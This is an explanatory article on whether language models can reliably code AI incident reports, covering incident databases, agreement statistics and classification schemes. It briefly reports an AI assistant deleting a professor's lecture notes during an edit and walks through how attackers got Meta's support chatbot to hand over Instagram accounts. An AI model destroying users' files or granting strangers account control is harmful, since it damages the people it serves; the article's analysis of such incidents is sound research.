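# Can language models classify AI incident reports reliably?

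## AI incident reports and why databases use language models to sort them

An AI incident is an event in which an artificial intelligence system contributed to harm or to a near miss. Examples include a robotaxi hitting a pedestrian, a fraudster cloning a voice, and a lawyer filing a brief that cites cases a chatbot invented. Several organisations compile public databases of these incidents, mostly from news articles. The precedent is aviation, where authorities have long recorded accidents and near misses so that others can learn from them.

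Articles about AI incidents are hard to analyze until someone sorts them into categories such as fraud, discrimination, malfunction or deliberate misuse. Sorting them by hand is slow, so large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now do much of it. Some published figures about which AI harms are growing therefore rely on labels that no person assigned. People can check the labels by having trained humans label the same incidents independently and comparing the results.

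### One incident, many reports

The AI Incident Database, one of the best known of these collections, accepts any alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment in which an AI system played an important role. It records publicly documented allegations and does not rule on each claim (Atherton and McGregor, 2026, *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*).

The other widely used definition comes from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of 38 mostly high-income countries. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* defines an "incident" as an event where an AI system's development, use or malfunction directly or indirectly led to actual harm. An event that could plausibly lead to such harm is a "hazard". The two definitions differ on near misses, which complicates adding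 up figures from both sources. If a bank employee stops a voice-cloning scam just before the victim transfers the money, Atherton and McGregor count that as an incident, but under the OECD's wording it looks more like a hazard.

A report is a single source document, usually a news article, about an incident. Distinguishing reports from incidents matters because reports of the same incident can differ. *Automating AI Failure Tracking* (Russo, Orlando and colleagues, 2025) reproduces an example, Incident 2 in the AI Incident Database. According to the database's description, 24 Amazon workers in New Jersey went to hospital after a warehouse robot punctured a can of bear repellent. One article opens with one worker in critical condition and another 54 needing treatment, and attributes the puncture to "an automated machine". Another reports 24 workers in hospital and 54 affected in all, calls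 the machine a robot, and adds that Amazon was hardly at fault. Someone who had read only the opening of the first article might reasonably doubt that AI was involved.

Big stories attract many more reports. Incident 634, a fraud that cost a company about $25 million, has 30. One of them, the AI Incident Database's *Report 3624*, is a HuffPost article that opens by describing how deepfakes (AI-made imitations of real people) on a video call fooled a Hong Kong employee of an unnamed multinational. Prakash (2024), in *A deepfake 'CFO' tricked the British design firm*, identified the company as the engineering firm Arup. Counting reports instead of incidents would count this one fraud 30 times.

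### Three public collections

The Responsible AI Collaborative runs the AI Incident Database, which launched in 2020. Anyone may submit a report. Human editors then decide whether it concerns an event already on file. If the event is new, they write a title and a short neutral description and record who built the system, who used it and who was harmed. For *Does artificial intelligence harm labour?*, Ledford (2025) downloaded the whole collection on 1 August 2024 and got 721 incidents with 3,545 reports. By 11 November 2026, the serial numbers of incidents on the database's home page had reached 1814, which is probably a little above the true count because editors retire numbers when they merge duplicates. The database has grown quickly of late. Atherton's *AI Incident Roundup* (2026) reports that editors added 148 incidents between May and July 2026, and the numbering had advanced by almost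 200 more by early November.

The OECD's monitor, which opened to the public in 2023, starts from news articles and uses software for nearly all the work that editors do at the AI Incident Database. A commercial service called Event Registry processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event into clusters. The monitor takes the clusters that touch on AI, about 1,000 a day. According to the OECD, a small language model (OpenAI's GPT-4o mini) then discards clusters that seem irrelevant, and a larger one (GPT-4o) sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated events.

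The models then classify each article separately, and the cluster takes the most common label. If a model first calls an event an incident but two of its three articles are labelled hazards, the event becomes a hazard. A third model, o3-mini, writes the title, summary and descriptive labels from three articles in different outlets. Finally, to check for duplicates, the software finds the ten most similar summaries already in the monitor, and o3-mini decides whether the new event belongs with any of them.

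The weak point of the OECD's monitor is that it adds articles to an event for only four days after the event first appears. The OECD warns that later articles are likely to end up as a separate event. News of lawsuits, verdicts and victims' names tends to come out well after that. At the AI Incident Database, an editor would add it to the existing incident.

On 12 November 2026 the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* held about 18,935 incidents and hazards, roughly ten times the AI Incident Database's total. Its entries include duplicates and composite narratives, which describe a pattern or many cases at once instead of one event, so the larger total doesn't mean ten times the harm. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) searched the monitor's US entries for cases of chatbots encouraging self-harm, or failing to discourage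 it, and found 77 matches for 2025. After they removed duplicates and composite narratives, three individual cases remained.

The third collection is the AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies) Repository. According to the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI*, it began in June 2019 as a private project on the reputational risks of AI and later became an open public-interest resource. Its scope is wider than that of the other two because it accepts controversies as well as harms. On its submission form, *Report an AI, algorithmic or automation incident or controversy*, AIAAIC particularly requests cases of demonstrable harm and cases where secrecy about a system contributed to a backlash. The maintainers review each submission against a user guide. AIAAIC's description of the repository, quoted in beSpacific's *AI, algorithmic, and automation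 incidents and controversies*, lists "1,000+" entries but gives no date, so the figure is only a minimum.

### What coding means

In text research, "coding" means assigning each item to categories by written rules. This sense of the word is unrelated to programming. The rules and definitions make up the codebook, the person or machine applying them is the coder, and the category an incident receives is its label. In the bear-spray case, a coder might label the kind of harm (physical injury), who suffered it (workers) and whether anyone intended it (apparently not). The codebook might also include a category for what went wrong inside the robot, but the quoted articles contain almost no information about that.

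*Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) describes two codebooks that researchers have applied to the database by hand. One, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), focuses on harm. Its coders record whether the harm was tangible or intangible, what kind it was, and whether it has happened or only might. The other, called Goals, Methods, and Failures, focuses on causes. Its coders record the system's purpose, the technique it used and the technical fault that produced the failure. News articles seldom establish the technical fault, so the coders also mark whether each answer is known or only likely.

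To use a language model as the coder, the operator gives it the codebook's definitions and the text of one or more reports and asks for a label, often with a reason. Older automatic classifiers had to learn each category from examples that humans had already labelled. Because a language model can work from a written definition, adding a category can be as simple as writing a paragraph. The OECD moved from the older technique to language models in November 2024.

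The monitor prints the model's reasoning under each entry, so readers can easily follow how it classified the report. In November 2026 it listed a case in which Anthropic's Claude deleted a law professor's lecture notes during a routine edit. The classifying model labelled the harm "Economic/Property" and the sector education. It chose "incident" over "hazard" because the deletion had happened, even though the professor later recovered the files. A human coder might have called it a near miss.

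Another entry from the same day, about a police commissioner in Hyderabad who warned banks about AI-assisted hacking, is harder to defend. According to the machine-written summary, the hacking had already resulted in "significant financial fraud", but the machine-written reason for labelling the event a hazard was that no actual harm had yet occurred.

A model used this way classifies incidents using only the material its operator provides, and the OECD does not independently verify the articles. Even a correct label therefore describes only what journalists reported about an event.

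### Why databases automate the work

Databases use language models because there are too many reports for people to sort. No team of editors could realistically read 1,000 news clusters a day, and hand-coding has lagged even at the much smaller AI Incident Database. In 2024, Paeth and colleagues reported that it held more than 750 incidents, of which coders had applied the CSET codebook to 214 and the Goals, Methods, and Failures codebook to 188. Too few coders is only part of the explanation, since CSET intended its work partly to illustrate what annotation could do. Matching a new report to the right incident, the step before coding, is also a bottleneck when editors do it manually, and Russo and colleagues add that individual judgement can make the results inconsistent. They built software that ranks existing incidents by their similarity to a new report. Its ranking scores rose by 15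 to 25 percentage points when it used the description as well as the title, which suggests that coding from headlines alone to save money would make the results less reliable.

The second reason, which may matter more in the long run, is that codebooks reflect the questions people had when they wrote them, and people keep having new ones. Ledford wanted to know how AI was affecting workers, but the AI Incident Database offered no direct way to filter for them. Ledford instead searched 3,545 articles for terms such as "hiring", "scheduling" and "compensation", which turned up 126 incidents, and then sorted those by hand. Only 57 were about labour. "Compensation" was an especially poor search term, with only 11 relevant incidents out of 33.

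A language model could apply a written definition of "labour-related" to every incident on file, including those without the chosen keywords, and repeat the process when the definition changes. It might not pick the same 57, however. The OECD is using its current method to relabel entries from before November 2024, and the AI Incident Tracker at MIT has used a language model to classify the whole AI Incident Database under four different schemes.

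### Who uses the results

Wei and Heim (2026), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, list several uses for incident data: preventing repeats of past harms, spotting new kinds of risk, checking whether safeguards work, and pricing insurance. Academic researchers also use the collections. *Who is Responsible When AI Fails?* (2025) derives a classification of privacy and ethical failures from 202 AIAAIC entries. An OECD paper, *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media*, sorts the monitor's contents into 14 themes and tracks how press attention shifts among them. The yearly totals reach a much wider public through the AI Index, an annual statistical report, and Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025), which cautions that the totals for past years keep changing.

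Demand for estimates of AI harm trends seems to exceed supply. Mengesha and colleagues surveyed 44 people who work on AI risk in government, industry, research and civil society, and 95% said they would use other people's estimates if the methods were sound. The same group attributes the reliance on press reports to gaps in disclosure rules. The EU's AI Act requires companies to report serious incidents to the authorities, but doesn't require those authorities to pool or publish the reports. The California and New York laws cover only a handful of frontier developers and don't require public disclosure either.

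Reliance on the press limits what any coder can achieve. Mengesha and colleagues note that news-based collections over-represent sudden, dramatic events reported in English and under-represent slow or diffuse harm. The OECD's *Event Registry data* describes a feed of more than 150,000 English-language articles a day, although the monitor also carries entries from Serbia, Türkiye and Korea. Human curation also distorts the collections. At least 15 of the 148 incidents that the AI Incident Database added between May and July 2026 concern Kosovo, because Atherton had noticed manipulated election media there and worked backwards through the local press. Atherton warns against reading such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurs.

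Even if every report were classified correctly, these databases would not give a complete count of AI incidents. Mengesha and colleagues estimated, by a rough extrapolation from OpenAI's published figures, that US users had about 4 million conversations in 2025 in which a chatbot encouraged suicidal thoughts or self-harm or failed to discourage them. When they searched the AI Incident Database for such cases from the same year, they found 12 entries.

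## How agreement between coders is measured and how much is enough

Researchers use several statistics to compare a model's labels with those people gave the same incidents. The choice of statistic can determine whether the same labels look good or useless.

### One hundred incidents, coded twice

The table below is a constructed example in which a human and a model each sorted the same 100 incidents into theft, misuse and malfunction. We assume for now that the human is right.

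| Human's label | Model: theft | Model: misuse | Model: malfunction | Human's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theft | 9 | 1 | 0 | 10 |
| Misuse | 12 | 36 | 2 | 50 |
| Malfunction | 1 | 3 | 36 | 40 |
| Model's total | 22 | 40 | 38 | 100 |

The simplest measure is percent agreement, the share of incidents that both coders labeled the same way. Those incidents lie on the table's diagonal, and there are 81 of them (9 + 36 + 36), so agreement is 81%.

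That sounds respectable, but a report using the model's totals would list 22 thefts where the human found 10. The model's errors don't cancel out because most of them add to the theft count. It classified 12 of the human's misuse cases as theft (a voice-cloning scam could plausibly go under either) and only one of the human's theft cases as misuse.

Precision and recall show this. Precision is the share of the incidents given a label that were labeled correctly, and recall is the share of the incidents belonging under a label that the model found. The model labeled 22 incidents as theft, and 9 of them were, so its precision for theft is 41%. It found 9 of the 10 actual thefts, so its recall is 90%. For misuse, precision is 90% and recall is 72%. For malfunction, they are 95% and 90%. Dividing recall by precision gives the factor by which the model overcounts a category, which is 2.2 for theft.

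Precision and recall require a set of labels that can be treated as correct. If there is no reason to trust one coder over the other, the two measures only describe how the coders differ, and swapping the coders swaps precision and recall.

### Subtracting chance

Two coders who picked labels without reading anything would still agree some of the time. Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for this:

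$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each coder uses each label. In the example, the human uses "theft" for 10% of incidents and the model for 22%, so by chance both would choose it for 0.10 × 0.22 = 2.2% of incidents. The same calculation gives 20% for misuse and 15.2% for malfunction. These add up to a chance agreement of 37.4%, so kappa is (0.81 − 0.374) / (1 − 0.374), or about 0.70. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement no better than chance, and a negative value means agreement worse than chance.

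Correcting for chance matters most when one category dominates. The AI Incident Database's *MIT* page covers 988 incidents that software has labelled by timing: 958 post-deployment, 22 pre-deployment and 8 other. If all those labels are right, a coder who always answered "post-deployment" without reading any articles would agree with 97% of them. Chance agreement would also be 97%, so kappa would be zero. The coder would miss all 30 exceptions, the only incidents where the timing label is informative.

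High agreement with a low kappa also occurs with real coders. In *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs* (2025), three language models annotated the same answers. On one category they agreed most of the time because they labelled nearly every answer "no", but they disagreed on which answers were the exceptions. Kappa averaged 0.118 across all the comparisons. With human raters, *The development and evaluation of the Patient-Controlled Admission Fidelity Checklist* reports one item with 97% agreement and a multi-rater kappa of 0.027.

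Some statisticians regard this as a defect and call it the kappa paradox. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* holds two coders' accuracy fixed, varies how common one category is, and concludes that kappa becomes misleadingly low once that category covers more than about 60% of cases. If two coders each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 90% of the time, independently of each other, they agree on 82% of cases however common "yes" is. Their kappa is 0.64 when "yes" is the right answer half the time, but 0.17 when "yes" is right only 3% of the time.

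The statistician Kilem Gwet proposed an alternative to kappa, AC1, that estimates chance agreement differently and stays high when one category is much more common than the others. In *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (2026), annotators answered "yes" to one question in only 11.8% of cases. For the same set of answers, kappa was 0.411 and AC1 was 0.846.

For incident data, the low kappa seems more useful. In the 3% case above, about 78% of the incidents that either coder marked "yes" would be false alarms, and anyone counting those incidents needs to know that. The coder who always answers "post-deployment" also gets an AC1 of 0.97. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* warns that AC1 and kappa aren't comparable, so the usual verbal labels for kappa don't apply to AC1. It is probably safest to publish raw agreement and kappa together, with precision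 and recall for the rare category.

### Ordered scales and larger teams

Plain kappa counts every disagreement equally. That makes sense for theft against malfunction, but on a severity scale from 1 to 5, rating an incident 1 instead of 2 is a smaller mistake than rating it 1 instead of 5. Quadratic weighted kappa charges each disagreement the square of the distance between the two ratings:

$$\kappa_w = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i,j}(i-j)^2\,O_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j}(i-j)^2\,E_{ij}}$$

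$O_{ij}$ is the share of incidents that the first coder rated $i$ and the second rated $j$, and $E_{ij}$ is the share expected by chance. A gap of one step has a weight of 1 and a gap of four steps has a weight of 16.

A coder can score well on quadratic weighted kappa without ever matching the human. If the human rates four incidents 1, 2, 3 and 4 and the model rates them 2, 3, 4 and 5, exact agreement is zero, but quadratic weighted kappa is 0.71. A database using the model's ratings would report two incidents at level 4 or higher, while the human found only one. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) also reports exact matches, which is worth doing.

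Krippendorff's alpha is based on disagreement. To calculate it, divide the coders' actual rate of disagreement ($D_o$) by the rate that chance alone would produce ($D_e$), then subtract the result from 1. In the constructed table, $D_o$ is 19%. *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability* (Krippendorff, 2011) calculates $D_e$ by pooling both coders' labels (here, 32 theft, 90 misuse and 78 malfunction) and finding the probability that two labels drawn at random from the pool differ. That probability is 62.3%, so alpha is about 0.695.

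The same formula handles any number of coders, ordered scales, and incidents that some coders skipped, so it suits a database whose volunteers each label whatever they have time for. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) recommends Cohen's kappa only when the same two coders label every item. Failing to report any chance-corrected statistic may be a bigger problem than misusing kappa. Of 55 papers on evaluating AI agents that Caban surveyed, 26 reported none.

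Alpha and kappa nearly coincide in the constructed table, but they can diverge in a way that matters for machine coding. Hayes and Krippendorff (2007), in *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data*, object that kappa takes each coder's own habits as the baseline, so systematic disagreement can raise the score. Imagine two coders who agree on 60 of 100 yes-or-no questions, 30 of them "yes" and 30 "no". If their 40 disagreements split evenly, kappa is 0.20. If the first coder said "yes" in all 40, kappa rises to 0.31. Alpha is 0.20 either way. A model that overuses one label is in the position of that first coder, so alpha is the safer choice. (James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, an otherwise useful guide, describes the two statistics as equivalent for two coders and unordered categories. The example shows that they aren't.)

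Readers need to know whether an agreement statistic, whichever one a study uses, treated the categories as ordered. In an example from Hayes and Krippendorff, five people read newspaper articles about an election and rated the challenger's prospects on a four-step scale from sure loser to likely winner. Alpha was 0.76 when the calculation treated the steps as ordered. It fell to 0.48 when the calculation ignored the order, because most disagreements were only one step apart.

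### How many incidents a test needs

All these figures come from samples, and small samples leave wide margins of error. If a model matches the human on 8 incidents out of 10, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 49% to 94% (using Wilson's method, a standard formula for proportions). On a yes-or-no question, that model could be as bad as a coin toss or close to perfect. With 80 matches in 100, the interval is 71% to 87%. The pilot test of MIT's tracker used only ten incidents, so its percentages have wide margins of error.

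Recall and precision for a single category are often calculated from fewer incidents than the full sample, which makes them less certain. The constructed table has 100 incidents, but the human found only ten thefts, so the confidence interval for recall on theft is about 60% to 98%. Precision is calculated from the 22 incidents that the model labeled as theft, and its interval is 23% to 61%. The interval for the overall kappa of 0.70 is roughly 0.58 to 0.81. Halving the width of any of these intervals takes about four times as many incidents.

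Hayes and Krippendorff estimate the margin of error for alpha by bootstrapping, or recomputing the statistic thousands of times on random redraws from the data. In their newspaper example, the interval was 0.71 to 0.81. From the same redraws, they estimated a probability of about 1% that the true value was below 0.70 and about 95% that it was below 0.80. They recommend this approach over the more common test of whether agreement beats chance, because agreement can easily beat chance and still leave too much disagreement for practical use.

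### Where the thresholds come from

Researchers most often cite the scale in *The Measurement of Observer Agreement for Categorical Data* (Landis and Koch, 1977). On this scale, agreement is slight for a kappa up to 0.20, fair up to 0.40, moderate up to 0.60, substantial up to 0.80, and almost perfect above that. Landis and Koch called these divisions "clearly arbitrary" and offered them as benchmarks for discussing one example, in which two neurologists classified the same patients for multiple sclerosis.

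Krippendorff's thresholds are stricter. Caban reports them as an alpha of at least 0.80 for reliable conclusions and at least 0.667 for tentative ones.

The constructed table's kappa of 0.70 has a different label on nearly every scale. Landis and Koch call it "substantial". *Classification of distal radius fractures in children* lists their scale alongside that of the statistician Joseph Fleiss, on which it is "fair to good". It is "moderate" on McHugh's scale. According to *Evaluating inter-rater reliability*, McHugh thought "substantial" was misleading for a value of 0.61 in settings such as clinical laboratories, where that much error would matter. Krippendorff would allow only tentative conclusions. With a sample of 100, the margin runs from 0.58 to 0.81 and includes both of Krippendorff's thresholds, so the true value could be below, between or above them.

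These cut-offs are conventions. How much disagreement is tolerable depends on how the labels will be used, so Caban proposes a minimum alpha of 0.67 for exploratory work, 0.70 for scoring safety and risk, and 0.80 for scores that decide whether to deploy a system or that go into a regulatory report. Varying the threshold by use is more sensible than applying one scale to everything, but Caban's exact figures are also conventions.

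Overall agreement can also meet a threshold when agreement on one category is poor. In the constructed table, kappa is 0.87 for malfunction against everything else but only 0.49 for theft against everything else. The overall figure clears Krippendorff's lower threshold even though the model's coding more than doubles the count of thefts. Anyone who plans to publish counts by category should therefore set a minimum level of agreement for each category, preferably before seeing the results.

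### The argument over the human baseline

Fixed thresholds don't account for how hard the task is. The main alternative is a human baseline, in which two or more people label the same incidents independently, and the model passes if its labels agree with theirs about as well as their labels agree with each other.

There is a good case for using agreement between people as the baseline for a model. When articles are vague and definitions overlap, careful people will disagree, and it would be odd to require a model to agree with each of them more than they agree with each other. The baseline also fits the decision being made, which is usually whether to replace a person with a model. In *A Think Block Is Conditioning, Not a Plan* (2026), four people and a model graded the same 168 images. Weighted kappa averaged 0.531 between pairs of people and ranged from 0.532 to 0.581 between the model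 and each person. The paper concludes that a fifth person would not have made the measurement more reliable.

Human coders have to work separately. In *Inter-coder agreement in ATLAS.ti*, Krippendorff warns that coders who discuss the instructions or settle doubtful cases by consensus reach deceptively high agreement.

A more common problem is comparing the model and the humans against different labels. Many tests, including MIT's pilot, score the model against a consensus label but use agreement between individual humans as the baseline, which favours the model. Suppose two humans and a model each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 80% of the time, independently. The humans will agree with each other 68% of the time (64% both right, 4% both wrong). If they then discuss every case and always arrive at the correct label, the model will match their consensus 80% of the time. The model will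 appear to outperform the humans by 12 percentage points, although all three are equally accurate.

The image study shows how much a model's agreement score depends on whether it is compared with individual people or with their majority label. The model that had done about as well as individual people reached a kappa of 0.729 against the majority label, higher than the kappa between any two people. In *SciFigQual-Bench* (2026), a test of how well models judge scientific figures, a model came within one point of the average human rating 93.4% of the time, while pairs of humans came within one point of each other only 71.5% of the time. The paper cautions that its scores against averages are not evidence of superhuman performance at checking captions.

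A fairer design compares each human with the average of the other humans, and the model with a similar average. In the image study, this left the model only a little ahead, with a correlation of 0.698 against 0.587 to 0.657 for the people, and the model had a slight advantage because it was compared with an average of four people instead of three. *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (2025) describes another fairer design, which adds the model to the pool of human coders and computes alpha for the mixed group. If alpha barely changes, the model disagrees with people about as much as they disagree with one another.

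Even a fair comparison is weak evidence that the labels are correct. Krippendorff distinguishes stability (whether a coder repeats their own labels), replicability (whether independent coders reach the same labels) and accuracy (whether the labels match a trusted standard). A model's self-consistency is a form of stability, while the human baseline measures replicability. Krippendorff recommends replicability as the usual test because trusted standards are rare, but ranks it below accuracy as evidence.

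Agreement can be much higher than accuracy. If two people disagree on 40 incidents out of 100, at least one of them is wrong on each of those 40, so their average accuracy can't be above 80%. It could be far lower, because they may share mistakes on the other 60. Caban describes agreement on a distorted signal as only "agreement on distortion". For example, if two people and a model all read the same article blaming a robot for a worker's error, they will probably all choose "malfunction" and agree perfectly on the wrong answer.

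Agreement between human coders can be too low to serve as a meaningful baseline for models. In *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026), people and models labelled the outcomes of research questions in astronomy, using labels such as "answered" and "not addressed". The human coders agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.17. Every model agreed with the expert more than that, but so low a figure is easy to exceed. The models agreed more with one another, and two leading models from different companies reached 0.60, but that may only reflect similar tendencies. The paper concludes that nobody can validate a judge, human or model, against "a reference that does not exist".

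A model can also get a respectable overall score without ever using some of the labels. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) had a model and two people make 50 judgements with five available labels. When the labels were reduced to a two-way split, the model agreed with one person better than the second person did, with a kappa of 0.76 against 0.68. But the model used only three of the five labels, while one person used four and the other used all five. In an incident database, the categories of harm that the model never used would appear never to occur.

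The human baseline can also be unfair to a model. James, citing Richie and colleagues, advises against treating human agreement as a hard upper limit on how well a machine can perform. A model that reads all 30 reports on the Arup fraud may notice a detail that a person skimming two of them missed, and its correct label will count as an error. Someone has to reread the articles to tell that case from a real mistake, because both lower the score in the same way.

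On balance, the human baseline is most useful as a test of the codebook. If trained people can't apply a category consistently, a model's agreement with any one of them means little, and a better model won't fix that. *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* sensibly proposes first cutting the number of labels, then rewriting the criteria as conditions a coder can check, and then requiring a minimum kappa between humans before scoring any model.

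## Choosing categories that separate what happened from how it happened

The constructed table of 100 incidents used three labels: theft, misuse and malfunction. "Theft" usually names an outcome (someone lost money, data or an account), while "misuse" and "malfunction" name mechanisms, or ways in which harm comes about. Every incident has both an outcome and a mechanism, so a coder who can pick only one label will often find that two fit. A voice-cloning scam, for example, is both theft and misuse. The model may therefore have filed 12 misuse cases under theft because both labels fit, without misreading any of the incidents.

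"Theft" is also ambiguous because it can mean stealing the AI itself as well as using AI to steal. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the categories of the AI Vulnerability Database, an open catalogue of weaknesses in AI systems, which include "model theft". The label "theft" could therefore cover both a fraudster who empties a bank account with a cloned voice and a rival who copies a company's model.

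No published study of AI incidents seems to use exactly these three labels. The schemes researchers use have some of the same problems, though, as a single event can show.

### Coding one account takeover

On 31 May 2026, instructions began circulating on Telegram for taking over Instagram accounts by chatting with Meta's AI support assistant. Krebs on Security (2026) describes a video in which the attacker connects from an internet address near the target's home town, requests a password reset and opens a chat with the assistant. The attacker tells it to link the account to a new email address, and the assistant sends that address a one-time code that allows the reset. Hackers posted pro-Iranian images on the accounts of the Obama White House and the US Space Force's most senior enlisted member. They also claimed to have seized short account names worth more than half a million dollars.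 The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1510* lists the retailer Sephora and the app researcher Jane Manchun Wong among the other reported targets.

All three simple labels fit because the attackers stole accounts, they misused a chatbot to do it, and the chatbot gave strangers control of accounts it should have protected. The OECD's *Hackers Exploit Meta AI Chatbot to Hijack Instagram Accounts* (2026), a machine-written entry in its monitor, attributes the harm to a malfunction in the chatbot's "security logic", although the entry's summary describes hackers exploiting a vulnerability. The entry has a separate field for types of harm, which lists reputational harm, economic or property harm, and harm to rights. The mechanism appears only in the text, where it is hard to count.

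Other schemes have separate categories for the mechanism. For the AI Incident Database, Atherton and McGregor suggest three "lenses". Misuse means that someone intentionally used AI to cause or assist harm. Failure means that a system did something harmful contrary to its task or to reasonable expectations. Security means that an attacker exploited a vulnerability or unsafe permissions.

Hoffmann (2025), in *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, derives six mechanisms from more than 200 incidents that CSET had annotated. Three involve an intention to harm:

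- **Harm by design:** the developer built the system for a harmful purpose.
- **Misuse:** a user turned the system to harmful ends that its developer did not intend.
- **Attacks on AI systems:** a cyberattack made the system behave harmfully.

The other three are unintentional:

- **AI failures:** the system made errors, malfunctioned or produced biased output.
- **Failures of human oversight:** the people supervising the system missed its mistakes or could not overrule them.
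- **Integration harm:** a working system did damage because of where and how an organisation deployed it. Starbucks's scheduling software, for example, matched staffing to predicted store traffic but left workers with erratic hours.

The AI Incident Database's MIT page describes the MIT tracker's causal and domain taxonomies. The causal taxonomy has separate fields for the entity a source presents as the main cause (human, AI or other), intent, and timing. The domain taxonomy sorts incidents by subject into seven domains, each with subdomains.

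Finally, *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) catalogues 487 events involving AI agents, systems that act through tools and delegated authority. The researchers disclose a conflict of interest, since their employer sells agent-security products. The registry has separate fields for whether anyone real suffered harm, what causal role the AI played, what triggered the event and how it became public. A demonstration that an attack is possible therefore doesn't count as harm.

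| Scheme | Best fit for the takeover | What else fits |
|---|---|---|
| Theft, misuse, malfunction | No clear winner | All three |
| AI Incident Database lenses | Security | Misuse, failure |
| CSET mechanisms | Attack on an AI system | AI failure |
| MIT causal taxonomy | Human, intentional, post-deployment | AI, unintentional, post-deployment |
| MIT domain taxonomy | 2.2, security vulnerabilities and attacks | 4.3, fraud and scams; 7.3, lack of capability or robustness |
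| Agent Incident Registry | Harm realized, agent acted, direct prompt injection | AI as target |

The security label is well supported, because Atherton and McGregor use a support chatbot manipulated into transferring account control as their example of that lens. The labels in the other rows come from applying each scheme's published definitions to the event, and a reasonable coder could dispute several of those labels.

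Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, would probably dispute the last one. Prompt injection means slipping in instructions that override a system's own, and Willison argues that this case barely qualifies because the attackers simply asked. On this view, Meta is at fault for letting a chatbot skip the whole account-recovery process. The security lens covers that reading because it includes unsafe permissions. Hoffmann's scheme has no obvious place for it, because integration harm requires that nobody is attacking or misusing the system.

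A subtler problem with the MIT causal taxonomy is that its intent field doesn't specify whose intent it records. A coder could defensibly label the takeover intentional by taking the hackers as the main cause, or unintentional by taking the chatbot as the main cause. Of the 988 incidents on the AI Incident Database's MIT page, 416 are labeled "intentional", but only 281 have a human as the main cause and 8 have "other", so at least 127 must combine "AI" with "intentional". Many of these are probably scams in which AI made the fake content and a person intended the harm, but the labels don't show this.

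The domain taxonomy mixes outcomes with mechanisms. "Misinformation" and "discrimination and toxicity" mostly describe what happened, whereas "malicious actors and misuse" and "AI system safety, failures and limitations" mostly describe how it happened. The takeover fits three subdomains, each in a different domain. Privacy and security has 76 incidents, malicious actors has 283 and system failures has 261. If coders usually put cases like this in either of the larger domains, attacks on AI systems would look much rarer than they are. MIT suggests scoring every domain's relevance to an incident instead of choosing a single domain, which would at least preserve the overlap.

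Labels with similar names aren't equivalent across schemes either. Hoffmann treats "nudify" apps, which turn ordinary photographs into fake nudes, as harm by design. In *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026) classify Spanish pupils' use of such an app on their classmates as malicious use. The two studies' misuse figures therefore count different things and can't meaningfully be added together.

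### How well people agree on each kind of field

The same study by Jiao and colleagues offers the most direct comparison of outcomes with mechanisms. It covers 1,331 incidents involving children, 1,143 from the OECD's monitor and the rest from AIAAIC and the AI Incident Database. Two researchers coded the incidents independently, then settled disagreements by discussion. They labeled each incident with one harm to the individual child, one harm to wider society, and one primary "failure mode", the mechanism most directly implicated in the harm.

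Jiao and colleagues measured agreement on a random sample of 150 incidents, before any discussion. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.73 for harm categories and 0.67 for failure modes. By Krippendorff's thresholds, both figures support only tentative conclusions, and the researchers treat every finding that depends on failure modes as provisional.

The gap of 0.06 is weak evidence that mechanisms are harder to code than outcomes, though they may be. The paper reports no margins of error, but a rough calculation from its category totals gives about 0.09 either way for each figure, so chance alone could explain the gap. It also reports a single alpha for harm categories, although its coders recorded two kinds of harm, and one may be harder to code than the other.

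The failure-mode categories also overlapped. Agreement was lowest on distinguishing violations of social norms from breaches of regulation, and improper use from malicious use. A company that gives 13-year-olds a chatbot willing to discuss adult topics may well be violating both a norm and a regulation, but the coders had to choose one. Outcome categories with that much overlap would probably have produced low agreement too. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2025), the study of 499 incidents that inspired the one on children, let coders mark every failure mode that applied, so they did not have to choose one.

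Outcomes are not always easy to classify either. In MIT's pilot, two expert reviewers reached a quadratic weighted kappa of only 0.31 on the severity of harm, which is almost purely a question of outcome. They reached 0.56 on the risk level under the EU AI Act. The causal taxonomy was the only one on which every model comfortably exceeded the agreement between the two reviewers. This is only weak evidence against the idea that mechanisms are inherently harder to classify, because the pilot covered ten incidents, each causal field has only three options, and nearly every incident in the database is "post-deployment".

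A better predictor of agreement may be whether news articles state the answer. For *What Comes After Harm?* (2025), three coders labelled 200 AIAAIC incidents by what anyone did to repair the harm and who was responsible for doing it. The paper reports reliability of 93% for the actions and 90% for who was responsible for them. These percentages aren't comparable with alpha, and neither field is an outcome or a mechanism in the sense used here. But journalists tend to report apologies, refunds and product withdrawals, whereas coders have to judge how severe a harm was and infer what someone intended.

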